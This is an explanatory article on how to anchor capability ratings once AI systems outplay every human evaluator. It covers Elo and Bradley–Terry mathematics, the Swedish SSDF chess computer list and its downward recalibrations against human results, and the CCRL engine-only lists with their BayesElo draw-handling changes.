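# Anchoring Capability Measurements When AI Systems Exceed Every Human Evaluator

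## How ratings work and why they need an anchor

Testers measure an AI system's ability by playing it against an opponent, asking it questions with known answers or having people judge its work. For decades people supplied the comparison by playing against the program, grading its answers or writing its tests. This no longer works in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, and roughly a decade later ordinary chess programs, called engines, were stronger than any human. The best engines now have ratings above 3600, against about 2800 for the best people, and no person plays well enough to check the difference. General AI models have begun to pass human experts in other fields, so their testers also have to work out how to put a number on an ability that no human can match, and how to know what the number means.

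### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the rating system that most of competitive chess uses. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, in 1970, as Levanzov (2026), in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating*, recounts. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected share is

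$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and A's expected share is 1/1.316, or 76%. The same formula, turned round, converts a score into a rating difference:

$$R_A - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E_A}{1 - E_A}$$

A player who scores 64% wins 1.78 game points for each one the opponent wins. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives a rating gap of 100 points. The same calculation gives a 200-point gap for a score of 76%.

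The 400 is a convention. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes by the University at Buffalo computer scientist Kenneth Regan, traces it to the American chess federation's older practice of sorting players into classes 200 points wide. Elo wanted a player rated one class above an opponent to score about 75%, and 400 is the round number that comes close. With 400 in the formula, a 75% score corresponds to a lead of about 191 points.

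| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 64% | 36 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 |

After each game or tournament, the federation changes a player's rating by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ sets how fast ratings change. If a player rated 1750 beats one rated 1950 and $K$ is 10 for both, the winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 7.6 points and the loser drops the same amount. When both players have the same $K$, the total number of points stays constant. The average rating in the pool (the set of players whose results connect them) therefore depends on the ratings players bring when they join and take with them when they leave. If everybody in a closed pool improves by the same amount, nobody's rating moves. Levanzov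 thinks this happens to juniors in countries such as Kazakhstan and Australia, who mostly play one another and often turn out to be underrated when they reach a world championship.

### Fitting a whole pool at once

Updating after every event suits people, whose strength changes. A particular version of an engine stays the same, so whoever compiles a list of engines can take all the games on record and look for the one set of ratings that fits them best. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each player $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$, with

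$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

This is the Elo formula in a different notation: put $\pi = 10^{R/400}$ and the two agree.

Any proposed set of strengths implies a probability for every result on record. The best-fitting set is the one that makes the product of all those probabilities as large as possible. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, goes through the calculus, which leads to a simple condition: each player's actual number of wins must equal the number that the model predicts against the opponents that player really met. No formula yields the answer directly, so a computer starts from arbitrary strengths and repeats Zermelo's correction,

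$$\pi_i' = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

where $w_i$ is the player's number of wins and $n_{ij}$ the number of games between $i$ and $j$. Players with more wins than the current strengths predict move up, players with fewer move down, and the process stops when nobody moves.

An example in Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* shows why it helps to fit all the players' ratings together. A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. An older program, Elostat, replaced each player's opponents with a single imaginary opponent of average rating. From these three games it put B 218 points above C, although B and C drew their only game. Coulom's own program, which fits the whole pool and also allows for draws and the advantage of playing White, puts them 16 points apart. *Ordo* (Ballicora, 2015) describes another widely available rating program for engines that also uses all the results at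 once.

The method gives finite best-fitting strengths only if, however the players are split into two groups, somebody in each group has beaten somebody in the other (*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). If one group wins every game against the other, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. Rating programs avoid this by adding a prior, a mild assumption that players are not too far apart. In Coulom's program, a single win puts two players 82 points apart, and ten wins out of ten put them 338 points apart. Both results are compatible with an arbitrarily large gap, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. The same would be true of a rating list that linked humans to superhuman engines through games the engines always won.

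### What fixes the level

Suppose A takes 64% of the points against B, B takes 76% against C, and A and C never meet. The model puts A 100 points above B and B 200 above C, and predicts that A would score about 85% against C. (This prediction can fail if C tends to beat A despite losing to B, and such cycles do occur in Go.) Ratings of 2800, 2700 and 2500 fit these results exactly, as do 300, 200 and 0, or 9300, 9200 and 9000. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, which stay the same when the same number is added to every rating. In Newman's notation, this is equivalent to multiplying every strength by a constant. More games make the estimated differences more precise but don't determine the overall level of the ratings.

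The results don't determine the overall level of the ratings, so the scale needs an anchor to set it. The anchor can be quite arbitrary. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so that a player's strength is the odds of beating an average member of the pool. Coulom's sample lists centre on zero. The American federation chose 1500 for an average club player. Someone compiling a rating list can also hold one reference engine's rating at a set number.

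In December 1999, Graham Laight asked an online computer chess forum whether the program Chess Tiger's rating of 2696 on the Swedish list of chess computers could be right, since only 11 people in the world had a higher FIDE rating. Another member replied that monkeys would have Elo ratings too if they played chess. Laight thought a monkey's rating would be about 100. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, disagreed. *Re: Chess Tiger – Is It Really 2696 ELO?* (Laight, 1999) quotes his argument that if the monkeys played only each other, some of them could easily pass 2800. Hyatt's arithmetic is correct. If every monkey starts at 2700, one that scores 64% against the average monkey will end up near 2800. That rating would correctly describe its standing among monkeys, but the monkey would still lose to a human beginner. To get a human rating, it would have to play rated humans.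 Laight did not accept that this ruined the Swedish list, because its compilers had used games against people to set its level.

A rating scale can have four separate properties. It can put the players in the right order. Its distances can have a consistent meaning, so that a 100-point lead predicts a 64% score at both the bottom and the top of the list. Its level can stay fixed, so that 2700 means the same strength this year and next. And it can be linked to something outside the pool, such as human players. A league table has only the order. A Bradley–Terry fit adds meaningful distances if the model suits the players. Holding a reference engine at 3000 adds a fixed level but does not link the ratings to human players, because somebody chose that number. The link requires results against outsiders or some other outside fact. The chess site Lichess tells its users that its ratings are often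 higher than FIDE's, but that the difference cannot be read as inflation because the two pools are separate.

A link can also go out of date. In another forum post, *Re: Odds of ratings drift*, Boak (1999) imagined a group of programs with sound ratings from many games against people. Their programmers then improve them, mostly in tactical calculation because long-term planning is harder to program, and test each new version only against recent older ones. The new versions win and their ratings climb, but they might have gained much less against strong humans, who would steer for positions where planning counts. Boak concluded that the ratings would be too high by human standards, and that nobody could calculate by how much until programs and people played again. The scenario was hypothetical, and engines have since surpassed people in every part of the game, but it still shows how ratings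 could drift from the human scale while every result within the pool remained consistent with them.

### When human opponents stop being informative

Games against people can't reliably anchor the ratings of the strongest engines, because people score too few points against them. Regan's notes put the engines four classes, or 800 rating points, above the best humans. (This figure is more an illustration than a measurement, because it compares ratings from two pools of players who rarely meet.) With an 800-point gap, the formula gives the human 1/101 of the available points, or about one point in 100 games, which might come from two draws and 98 losses. With a 900-point gap, it gives the human 0.56 points in 100 games, a difference of less than one draw. By a rough calculation, telling the two engines apart with reasonable confidence would take well over a thousand games, while about fifty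 are enough to distinguish an equal opponent from one who is 100 points stronger. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan estimates that all the notable matches between humans and computers over 40 years, under standard tournament conditions, add up to a few hundred games at most.

Levanzov notes that the rating formula loses much of its predictive value when two players are more than 400 points apart, where upsets are very rare. He also describes a FIDE rule that treats any larger gap as exactly 400.

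Engines therefore get their ratings from opponents close to their own strength. A strong human could once play an engine of similar level, that engine could play a slightly better one, and so on. Every step uses informative games, though people play only in the first. The random errors are tolerable. Eight steps of 100 points, each with an independent error of 15 points, give an error of about 42 points over the whole 800. Scale stretch is worse because its errors all add in the same direction. If games between engines exaggerate every difference by a tenth, the error reaches 80 points by the top, and playing more of these games will not reduce it.

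### Three ways of falling behind

In chess, the only problem for ratings is that people cannot beat the engines. Grandmasters can no longer grade an engine's moves reliably either, but ratings do not depend on their grades, because the rules decide who won. A beginner, or a few lines of code, can recognise checkmate between players of any strength. With other kinds of AI system, people may also be unable to judge which of two answers is better, or to set hard enough questions and check the replies.

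In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines designing a test for chess programs in 1970, when the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Asking grandmasters to grade the moves would have been sensible, and for decades the grades would have tracked real strength. In the late 1990s the test would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Ten years later the grades would have been worthless. Chess strength could still be measured because programs play each other. Manheim says those games showed that engines did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue, which a grandmaster who kept losing to them might not have been able to tell.

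Manheim doubts that the same solution is available in other fields. If a medical AI finds a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan, and the radiologists' labels are the answer key, the system's score goes down. Someone could check a year later whether the patient fell ill, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would. Treatments are even harder to assess, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them and so never find out that it was right. Self-driving cars have an objective measure in their accident rates, but they also have to keep to speed limits, so nobody learns whether they could drive much faster and still be safer than people. Test questions are limited too. *Measuring ASI*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, points out that tests written by people stop at what people already know, and proposes having the AI write tests for humans instead.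 Somebody would still need a way to confirm the AI's answers.

Manheim separates competitive fields from the rest, but his own examples suggest a slightly different division, between fields where outcomes can show who performed better and fields where a person has to judge. Cars do not compete, but their accidents can be counted. A later diagnosis can show that radiologists were wrong, although getting one takes time and money. Competition does not help if a person has to pick the winner. For example, readers can choose between two chatbots' answers to the same question, and the Bradley–Terry model can turn a million such choices into a ranking with small margins of error. That ranking measures success with readers, which reflects the quality of the answers only as far as readers can recognise it. Adding more readers of the same ability does not change that limit.

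## The Swedish chess computer list, 1984 to 2023

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) produced the list that rated Chess Tiger at 2696. From 1984 to 2023, its members rated chess computers by playing them against each other. Until 2000, they also adjusted the level of the ratings to fit results against people. They made no such adjustment afterwards, and the top rating rose by almost another thousand points.

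Göran Grottling, a newspaper journalist, worked out the first list over many evenings with paper, pencil and a pocket calculator. The association's magazine had printed results between chess computers for years, and Grottling told Mally (1990), in *Interview mit dem Interviewer*, that he wanted to turn them into numbers any chess player would understand. Members played the games at home on their own machines, at the tournament speed of 40 moves in two hours. By the end of 1994, according to a question-and-answer list SSDF issued around then, 132 testers had played well over 40,000 games. The busiest tester owned six computers and usually had three games going at once.

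Each entry on the list was a program on particular hardware, such as Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium. A normal match lasted 20 games. Testers avoided pairing machines more than 400 points apart, because the result would carry almost no information, and they deliberately included old machines among a newcomer's opponents. A programmer could tune a new program's opening moves to beat its current rivals, but had probably never seen all the old machines the testers owned. When SSDF dropped an obsolete machine from the printed list, it kept the machine's games in the calculation to keep the other ratings stable.

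Like the Elostat program, the calculation applied Elo's formula to a computer's percentage score and the average rating of its opponents. On the final list, the program Lc0 had scored 63% against opponents averaging 3493. The formula turns 63% into a lead of 93 points, which gives the published rating of 3586. This shortcut pulls ratings at both ends of a list towards the middle. A computer whose true rating is 2400, playing half its games against equals and half against machines rated 2000, should score about 70%. Its opponents average 2200, so the formula rates it at only about 2350. SSDF noticed that the list became "squeezed" as games accumulated, and suspected a flaw in Elo's system. The averaging may explain some of the squeeze. Luck may too, since a newcomer near the top after 100 games has probably been lucky. Mephisto Polgar entered at 2057 after 94 games and stood at 1973 after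 1,693.

### Seven cuts

Games between computers could not set the overall level of the ratings, so SSDF also entered computers in serious tournaments and used several hundred games against people with Swedish ratings. Grottling told Mally that games between computers had no justification of their own and were only a substitute for games against people, which nobody could organise in sufficient numbers. He would disown the list if he became convinced that games between computers had no bearing on play against people.

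The table in the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* article lists seven adjustments to the level, all downward, which implies that the ratings before each one were too high by human standards. The third column below shows the score, calculated from the size of each cut, that a computer would have made just before the cut against a person with the same rating. If the level had been right, every score would be 50%.

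| Year | Points cut | Implied score against an equally rated human | Total cut so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 49 | 43% | 49 |
| 1985–86 | 23 | 47% | 72 |
| 1986 | 17–22 | 47% | 89–94 |
| 1987 | about 3 | just under 50% | 92–97 |
| 1988 | about 18 | 47% | 110–115 |
| 1989 | about 70 | 40% | 180–185 |
| 2000 | 100 | 36% | 280–285 |

Several of these cuts are smaller than the uncertainty in the games behind them. From 1991 the level was based on 337 games, which gives a roughly calculated margin of error of about 27 points either way, too wide to detect a 3-point error. Still, if the errors had been random, some corrections would have raised the level, and none did.

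Grottling gave Mally two possible reasons. The 1984 level may have been too high, in which case the early ratings were never right. Or people may have become used to playing computers, so that the same machine could no longer earn the rating it would have earned in 1984. In that case, the early ratings may have been correct when SSDF published them. SSDF evidently partly accepted the second explanation, because it sometimes threw out older games against humans on the grounds that players had since learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses.

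Even the human scale was hard to establish. In about 1995, SSDF thought American ratings were roughly 150 points higher than Swedish ones, but in the version of the same text that Laight copied into the forum in December 1999, the difference was 50 points.

### The argument over 2696

Chess Tiger's rating set off a long argument on the computer chess forum. Silver (1999), in *SSDF ratings are 100% accurate*, agreed with Hyatt that the ratings had no bearing on humans, and so saw nothing to correct. Enrique Irazoqui, a regular on the forum, had suggested publishing relative ratings instead of absolute ones. In the thread where Boak discussed ratings drift, another member replied that most buyers of chess programs cared more about how computers did against humans.

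The association defended its ratings by saying that they agreed fairly well with the results of the Aegon tournament, a yearly event in the Netherlands in which computers played humans. This was the right kind of evidence, because SSDF had not used those games to calibrate its ratings. But the association gave no figures, and its statement dated from about 1995, when the best programs were rated about 250 points lower. Laight, who repeated the statement in 1999, thought another such tournament would cost about $120,000 and doubted that anyone would sponsor it.

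Boak (2000), in *Less Mud, More Light (see also comp-comp)*, objected that the original human opponents had been too weak. Most were well short of international master strength, and one can infer little from a sample about anything far outside its range. Results against such players could not show that a program deserved a rating near 2700, and they were also years out of date. Laight replied that by this reasoning nobody could compare a human rated 1500 with one rated 2800. Boak answered that human players of neighbouring strengths meet regularly at every level, so many overlapping results connect the bottom of the scale to the top, but no comparable results connected the strong programs of 1999 to people.

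Boak overstated the statistical rule. In 1990 a Mephisto machine of the generation that had played the calibration games was rated 1994 on the list, about 700 points below Chess Tiger's later rating. If a 100-point lead over another program always meant doing 100 points better against people, seven such steps would lead from 2000 to 2700, and it wouldn't matter that the humans in the original sample were weaker than that. The objection is serious only if gains against programs and gains against people differ in size, and Ratko Tomic argued four months later that they do.

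### Were the distances wrong too?

In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) disagreed with members who wanted to subtract 200 points from every rating on the list. He thought the top programs' ratings were too high by human standards and the bottom ones too low, because games between programs exaggerated the differences between them. The programs had much the same strengths (short-range tactics, prepared openings, endgame tables) and the same weakness in long-term planning, while human players differ from one another in more ways.

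Tomic illustrated this with steps in space. Suppose a program improves by two steps. If it can move in only one direction, it ends up two units from where it began. If it can move in two directions, it might take both steps in the first, both in the second, or one in each. Taking one in each leaves it only √2, or 1.41, units away. Tomic averaged the three cases and got 1.80. With three directions he got 1.71. (If the direction of each step is random, the mixed case is more common and the averages fall to 1.71 and 1.61.) So the same amount of improvement creates a bigger gap between players who can differ in only one way.

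This is an analogy, and playing strength may not behave like distance in space. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) describes a more concrete mechanism. If one program searches 17 moves deep and its opponent 15 or 16, the first program's search covers everything the second's does and more, so it wins many games. Humans don't calculate nearly that far ahead, so the extra depth matters less against them. Sonas adds that programmers could buy older programs, play thousands of games against them and find weaknesses in their opening preparation, which also does little to improve results against people.

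Figures that Grottling gave Mally in 1990 support the same conclusion. Computer chess people had long believed that doubling a program's speed raised its rating by about 100 points, an estimate based on games the program Belle played against itself at different settings. Grottling thought the gain was closer to 70 to 80 points against the mixed opponents on the Swedish list. The gain was larger between copies of the same program, as Tomic's argument would predict, although programs may also differ in how much they benefit from speed.

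Tomic proposed changing the 400 in the Elo formula. A smaller number shrinks every rating gap in proportion, so a 76% score means 200 points with a factor of 400, 150 with a factor of 300 and 100 with a factor of 200. He guessed that a value between 200 and 300 would suit games between programs, and wanted to fit it to results against people at both the weak and the strong end of the list. Others had already estimated how much games between computers exaggerate rating differences. Grottling mentioned in 1990 that Irazoqui believed they doubled the true differences, which corresponds to a factor of 200, and that the American chess writer Larry Kaufman put the ratio at 1.25, a factor of 320. Grottling saw no sign of doubling, but suspected a real effect somewhat smaller than Kaufman's.

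### The correction of August 2000

SSDF lowered every rating on its list by about 100 points, which left the differences between ratings unchanged. Its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, said in a statement reprinted by Sonas that the best programs on the latest hardware were not achieving the ratings that the list seemed to predict. SSDF estimated how far the list was off from recent tournament games between computers and people, which a forum member named Chris Carson had collected. Karlsson named three possible causes: differences between Swedish and international ratings, people learning to play computers, and a "spreading effect" in games between computers. He did not know how much each had contributed.

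The best programs were 600 or 700 points above the machines of the original calibration. If the spreading effect had caused the whole 100-point excess over that distance, the stretch would be modest, a ratio of about 1.2, which is close to what Grottling had suspected. But people learning to beat computers could have produced the same 100 points without any stretch.

The uniform cut also lowered the ratings of the old machines, which nobody had claimed were too high. In a 2005 forum exchange with Mike Byrne, Earl Fuller compared the old machines' Swedish ratings with ratings against people that an American magazine had published in 1994. The Tasc R30 had 2498 in the magazine and 2274 on the Swedish list, and the Mephisto Genius 68030 had 2476 and 2196. After adding 150 points to convert the Swedish ratings to American ones, the Tasc is still 74 points below its magazine rating and the Mephisto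 130 below. Restoring the 100 points from the cut puts the Tasc 26 points above its magazine rating and the Mephisto 30 below. This matches the prediction from Tomic's argument that the cut would make ratings more accurate at the top of the list but less accurate at the bottom, although the result depends heavily on the 150-point conversion, which is uncertain.

Walter Koroljow, another forum member, used Carson's collection to work out how precisely the human games could fix a rating. Koroljow (2000), in *Quantitative Implications of Chris Carsons' data*, took 154 games and concluded with about 95% confidence that at least one of the programs deserved 2496 or more. A second analysis that September, *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, used 168 games by 30 combinations of program and hardware. The computers won 78, drew 60 and lost 30, a score of 64.3% against people with an average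 international rating of 2419. A single program rated 2542 would be expected to score the same. (SSDF's shortcut of averaging the opponents would have given about 2522, because the opponents ranged from 2035 to 2795.)

The 30 entries differed in strength by unknown amounts, so Koroljow assumed an average rating and a spread, drew random ratings to match, simulated all 168 games and repeated this a million times. He rejected the assumed average if a score like the real one turned up in fewer than 5% of the runs. The averages he did not reject ranged from 2504 to 2579 with no spread, and from 2504 to 2595 with ratings spread over 400 points. Assuming ten fewer draws changed these limits by only two or three points.

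So the 168 games determined the average to within about 40 points either way, or less precisely if the programs differed a lot. Sonas says that SSDF's correction used about 100 games. By the same calculation, that 100-point correction is uncertain by about 50 points either way. Karlsson also had to guess at the effect of hardware, because Junior and Fritz had played their strongest human opponents on different machines from SSDF's.

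More games of the same kind might not have settled the matter, because the answer seems to have depended on which people played. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) found that the strongest programs did worse than expected against humans rated more than 100 points below them, and better than expected against players above 2600. Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two events in Argentina. Its performance rating was about 2740 in the stronger event and about 2620 in the other, where opponents averaged 120 points less. If the pattern is real, calibrating against weak players gives a program too low a rating, which is the opposite of what Boak feared.

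### 2607 to 3586

At the end of 2000 the top program, Fritz 6.0, had a rating of 2607. The top rating passed 2900 in 2006 and stood at 3502 in 2018. By late 2003 Sonas thought the upward drift had resumed. The best programs had gained about 200 points on the list in three years, while their performance against people had risen by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. The 62-point figure comes from a changing set of opponents and events, so it is hard to believe that the list exaggerated the gain more than threefold, but the two measures were clearly not rising at the same rate. Sonas also expected grandmasters and computers to stay closely matched, but within a few years computers were clearly stronger.

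*SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the last edition before SSDF closed the list, covers 164,540 games by 440 computers. Lc0 leads with a rating of 3586, with a margin of error of about 30, and the engine Stockfish 16 follows with 3582. The two drew their match 20–20. Eighteen points separate the first eight entries, less than the margin of error on any of them. The top rating on Sandin's list a year earlier was 3575.

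Ratings within the pool seem to have held steady. There is little sign that old machines' ratings fell as faster machines joined, as Byrne had expected. A Mephisto London from the mid-1990s was rated 2216 on the 2003 list, which ChessBase reprinted when Shredder became the first program above 2800, and 2195 on the final list. The difference is well within the margins of error.

As a human rating, 3586 is much less certain. Regan gives the world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak as 2882. If 3586 were on the same scale, the formula would predict fewer than two points for Carlsen in 100 games against the engine. The engine's human rating would be lower if the 2000 correction was right at about 2550, near Koroljow's average, and games between engines stretched every later gain. A list rating of 3586 would then correspond to about 3380 on the human scale with Kaufman's ratio of 1.25, and to about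 3070 with Irazoqui's ratio of 2. All three figures put the engine above every human, but they span about 500 points, and nothing in the list helps to choose between them. Later attempts to measure the stretch use other evidence. The rating also doesn't show how much better anyone could play, which depends on how far the engine is from perfect play.

People who use the series rarely mention any of this. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the Swedish figures and describes them simply as Elo ratings, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* relies on the list for its history of progress. Some later tables of year-end leaders no longer show the correction. They give Chess Tiger 2594 for 1999, about 100 points less than the list showed at the time, apparently because somebody applied the cut made in 2000 to the earlier years.

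A Swedish rating could predict how a computer would do against people only if people had taken a fair share of the points from computers rated not far below it. Those games had to be recent, because players kept learning, and had to include both weak and strong machines so that someone could check the rating gaps between them. SSDF could supply the other requirements itself: unchanged old machines, opponents close in strength, and testers with no commercial interest in the outcome. It did so for 39 years, but its human games ended in 1991, six years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A grandmaster would still have won most games against any machine on the list then, but chess players increasingly objected to computers in their tournaments.

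## The CCRL list, where engines play only engines

The Swedish association last calibrated its ratings against human players in 2000. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL, started five years later and rate engines only by their games against other engines. On May 16, 2026, the CCRL blitz list covered 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs (CCRL, 2026), about twelve times as many games as the Swedish testers played in 39 years. With that much data, luck explains little of the uncertainty in the ratings. Choices in the calculation matter more, especially how much a draw should count. In January 2024, a change to that setting lowered the ratings of many weaker engines by about 120 points, although their play had not changed.

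### Clocks and openings

Six volunteers were running most of the games in September 2026, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). Their computers differ in speed, so each tester adjusts the time limits to match a reference machine with an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. On that machine, the main list allows 15 minutes for 40 moves, and the blitz list allows two minutes for the game plus one second per move.

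To find the equivalent time for another computer, a tester times a standard calculation by the engine Stockfish 10. In the early years the standard was a calculation by Hyatt's program Crafty, which took 48 seconds on the reference machine of the day. If a tester's computer needed 55 seconds, the engines got 55/48 of the 40 minutes then allowed, or 46 minutes. An engine should therefore examine about as many positions on one tester's computer as on another's. (The match is imperfect for newer engines. Stockfish 10 came out before most engines began using neural networks to evaluate positions, and computers differ in how well they run those.)

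The rules also remove some factors that affected Swedish ratings. CCRL testers switch off any opening moves that a programmer has prepared, and both engines start from the same general-purpose openings of at most 12 moves per side. Engines may not learn from earlier games or think on the opponent's time. A pair of engines normally plays 30 games, or 60 if the pairing is interesting, so that no single opponent dominates a rating. Testers avoid pairing engines rated more than about 400 points apart.

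On the May 2026 blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 was first with a rating of 3792, Torch was second with 3785, and the tenth engine had 3752. The margins of error in the top ten range from 10 to 14 points. CCRL's software gives an 83% probability that Stockfish is stronger than Torch.

### The level is a convention

The games don't set the overall level of the ratings, so the CCRL chooses one that looks sensible beside other engine lists. It once took 100 points off every engine because its ratings were higher than those lists' ratings, as forum member Piotr Cichy pointed out to Hair in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*.

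Ratings from different lists can't be compared directly, because each pool has its own level. Chess Tiger, whose 2696 on the Swedish list started the argument of 1999, has a 2007 version rated 2704 on the CCRL blitz list. Eight years of programming and faster hardware surely improved it by more than eight points. The CCRL's own lists also differ. In September 2026 Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 in Fischer Random chess, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled order, and 3829 in Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces.

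Others have since used the CCRL's ratings to set the level of their own. *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) explains that when the website Chess.com began rating engines, it ran Ethereal on its own 90-processor hardware against engines from the CCRL blitz list. Ethereal performed at 3578, and Chess.com worked out every other engine's rating from that figure. Stockfish was rated 3791 in blitz and 3705 in the faster bullet games. Because Chess.com had set Ethereal's rating at 3578 in both, the difference means only that Stockfish's lead over Ethereal was smaller in bullet.

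### What a draw is worth

The CCRL computes its ratings with BayesElo, Coulom's program. Ordinary Elo predicts a player's share of the points and leaves open how much of it will come from draws. BayesElo has separate formulas for wins and losses, and treats the remaining probability as the chance of a draw. Write $f(x) = 1/(1+10^{-x/400})$ for the Elo formula and $D$ for A's rating lead over B. Leaving aside the advantage of playing White, which is worth about 33 points,

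$$P(\text{A wins}) = f(D-d), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = f(-D-d)$$

The draw parameter $d$ works like a handicap that each player has to overcome to win. Between equal players, $D$ is zero, so each wins with probability $f(-d)$ and they draw with probability $1 - 2f(-d)$. The draw probability is 27% for $d = 97.3$, a third for $d = 120$ and half for $d = 192$.

Coulom set the default $d$ at 97.3 because it best fitted 29,610 games from WBEC, a tournament series for engines. Those games date from the mid-2000s or earlier, when engines were much weaker and drew less often. Among the top ten on the May 2026 list, between 75% and 90% of games ended in draws. For equally matched engines to draw 85% of their games, $d$ would have to be about 436.

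The formulas also determine how much a draw counts. A little algebra gives

$$P(\text{draw}) = (10^{d/200} - 1)\; P(\text{A wins})\; P(\text{B wins})$$

Because the bracket does not contain the players' ratings, a draw has the same effect on the best-fitting ratings as one win for A plus one win for B. In ordinary Elo, two draws have that effect. Muller, in *EloStat, Bayeselo and Ordo*, gives the example of a match with 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses. Ordinary Elo counts this as 75 points to 25, while BayesElo counts it as 90 wins to 40, which is less one-sided, so the draws bring the two ratings closer together.

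Kaufman (2021), in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, asked how this affects the rating gap in a long match where one engine scores 76%. Ordinary Elo gives that engine a 200-point lead regardless of how many of its points come from draws. Another forum member ran BayesElo on 1,000 games with 48% draws and got a gap of 158 points. Kaufman assumed that without draws the gap would be the usual 200, but the formulas above give a gap of about 240 points for 760 wins and 240 losses. The same score can therefore produce a gap well below or well above 200 points, depending on whether the engines draw more or less often than $d$ implies.

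### The scale option

Since 2005, BayesElo has normally multiplied the ratings from this calculation by a factor before printing them. *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* quotes Coulom as saying that this makes them "look more like Elostat/SSDF ratings". With the factor applied, a small rating gap predicts the same score as it would in ordinary Elo. The factor is $1 - p^2$, where $p$ is the draw rate between equal opponents that $d$ implies. It is 0.925 for the default $d$ and 0.730 for $d = 200$.

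Setting the scale option to 1 turns the adjustment off. The CCRL did this for a time, and the engines Gull and Vitruvius were rated 71 points apart instead of 49. After a long forum argument, a CCRL tester posting as Modern Times announced a return to the default, adding "God knows if it is the right thing to do or not" (*Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, 2012).

The adjustment corrects for the draw rate that $d$ implies, and the engines may have a different one. Suppose two engines of similar strength draw a share $q$ of their games. The unscaled gap between them is then roughly the ordinary Elo gap divided by $(1-p)(1+q)$. Multiplying by $1 - p^2$ gives

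$$\text{BayesElo gap} \approx \text{ordinary Elo gap} \times \frac{1+p}{1+q}$$

If the engines draw exactly as often as $d$ implies, the two gaps agree. BayesElo shrinks the gap if they draw more often and stretches it if they draw less often. The table shows the effect on a score of 55% with the default scaling. The final column uses 194, the 2024 value from the CCRL's own games.

| Share of games drawn | Ordinary Elo gap | BayesElo gap, d = 97.3 | BayesElo gap, d = 194 |
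|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 37 | 43 |
| 50% | 35 | 29 | 35 |
| 85% | 35 | 24 | 28 |

A fixed $d$ therefore compresses the rating gaps at the top of a list, where engines draw most, relative to those at the bottom. Scaling cannot correct this, because it multiplies every rating by the same factor.

Large gaps shrink even when $d$ is right, because the scaling matches ordinary Elo exactly only for very small gaps. Kai Laskos, who took part in the 2012 quarrel, calculated the loss for $d = 200$ as 2% of a 100-point gap, 6% at 200 points, 15% at 400 and 25% at 800. Michel, in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, replied that hardly anybody measures an 800-point gap directly. If seven engines 100 points apart fill the space between the two, each step loses 2%, so the full gap also shrinks by only 2%. His reply works well for a list that avoids mismatches, but it does not address the squeeze in the table, which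 affects close opponents too.

### January 2024

The CCRL had seen signs of the problem before. In *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, Adam Hair, then a CCRL tester, told Coulom that the best-fitting $d$ for the main list was 137. Using it instead of the default widened the gap between the top and bottom engines from 1,392 points to 1,498. Hair also found that draws became more common as the players got stronger. A straight line fitted to the blitz games of the time gave a draw rate of about 19% at an average rating of 2000 and 36% at 3000. The group meant to adopt the estimated value, but in 2023 its lists were using 97.3.

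In the first week of January 2024, the testers tried again. Modern Times (2024), in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, ran all the main list's games through the rating program Ordo, which put the draw rate between equal engines at 49.6%. Another tester, Gabor Szots, used BayesElo to estimate $d$ from the same games and got 194, which implies a draw rate of 50.7%. Both figures are far above 27%, and over the following week the group recomputed all its lists with BayesElo estimating $d$ and White's advantage.

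Marcel Vanthoor, who writes an engine called Rustic, had expected it to be rated about 2170 and now expected about 2050. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, reported that engines below 2400 had lost 100 points or more, those near 3000 had lost much less, if anything, and Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. Shortly before, many of the same engines had risen by about 70 points when the CCRL removed games played at old time limits. An engine could therefore gain 70 points and then lose 120 within a short period without any change to its program.

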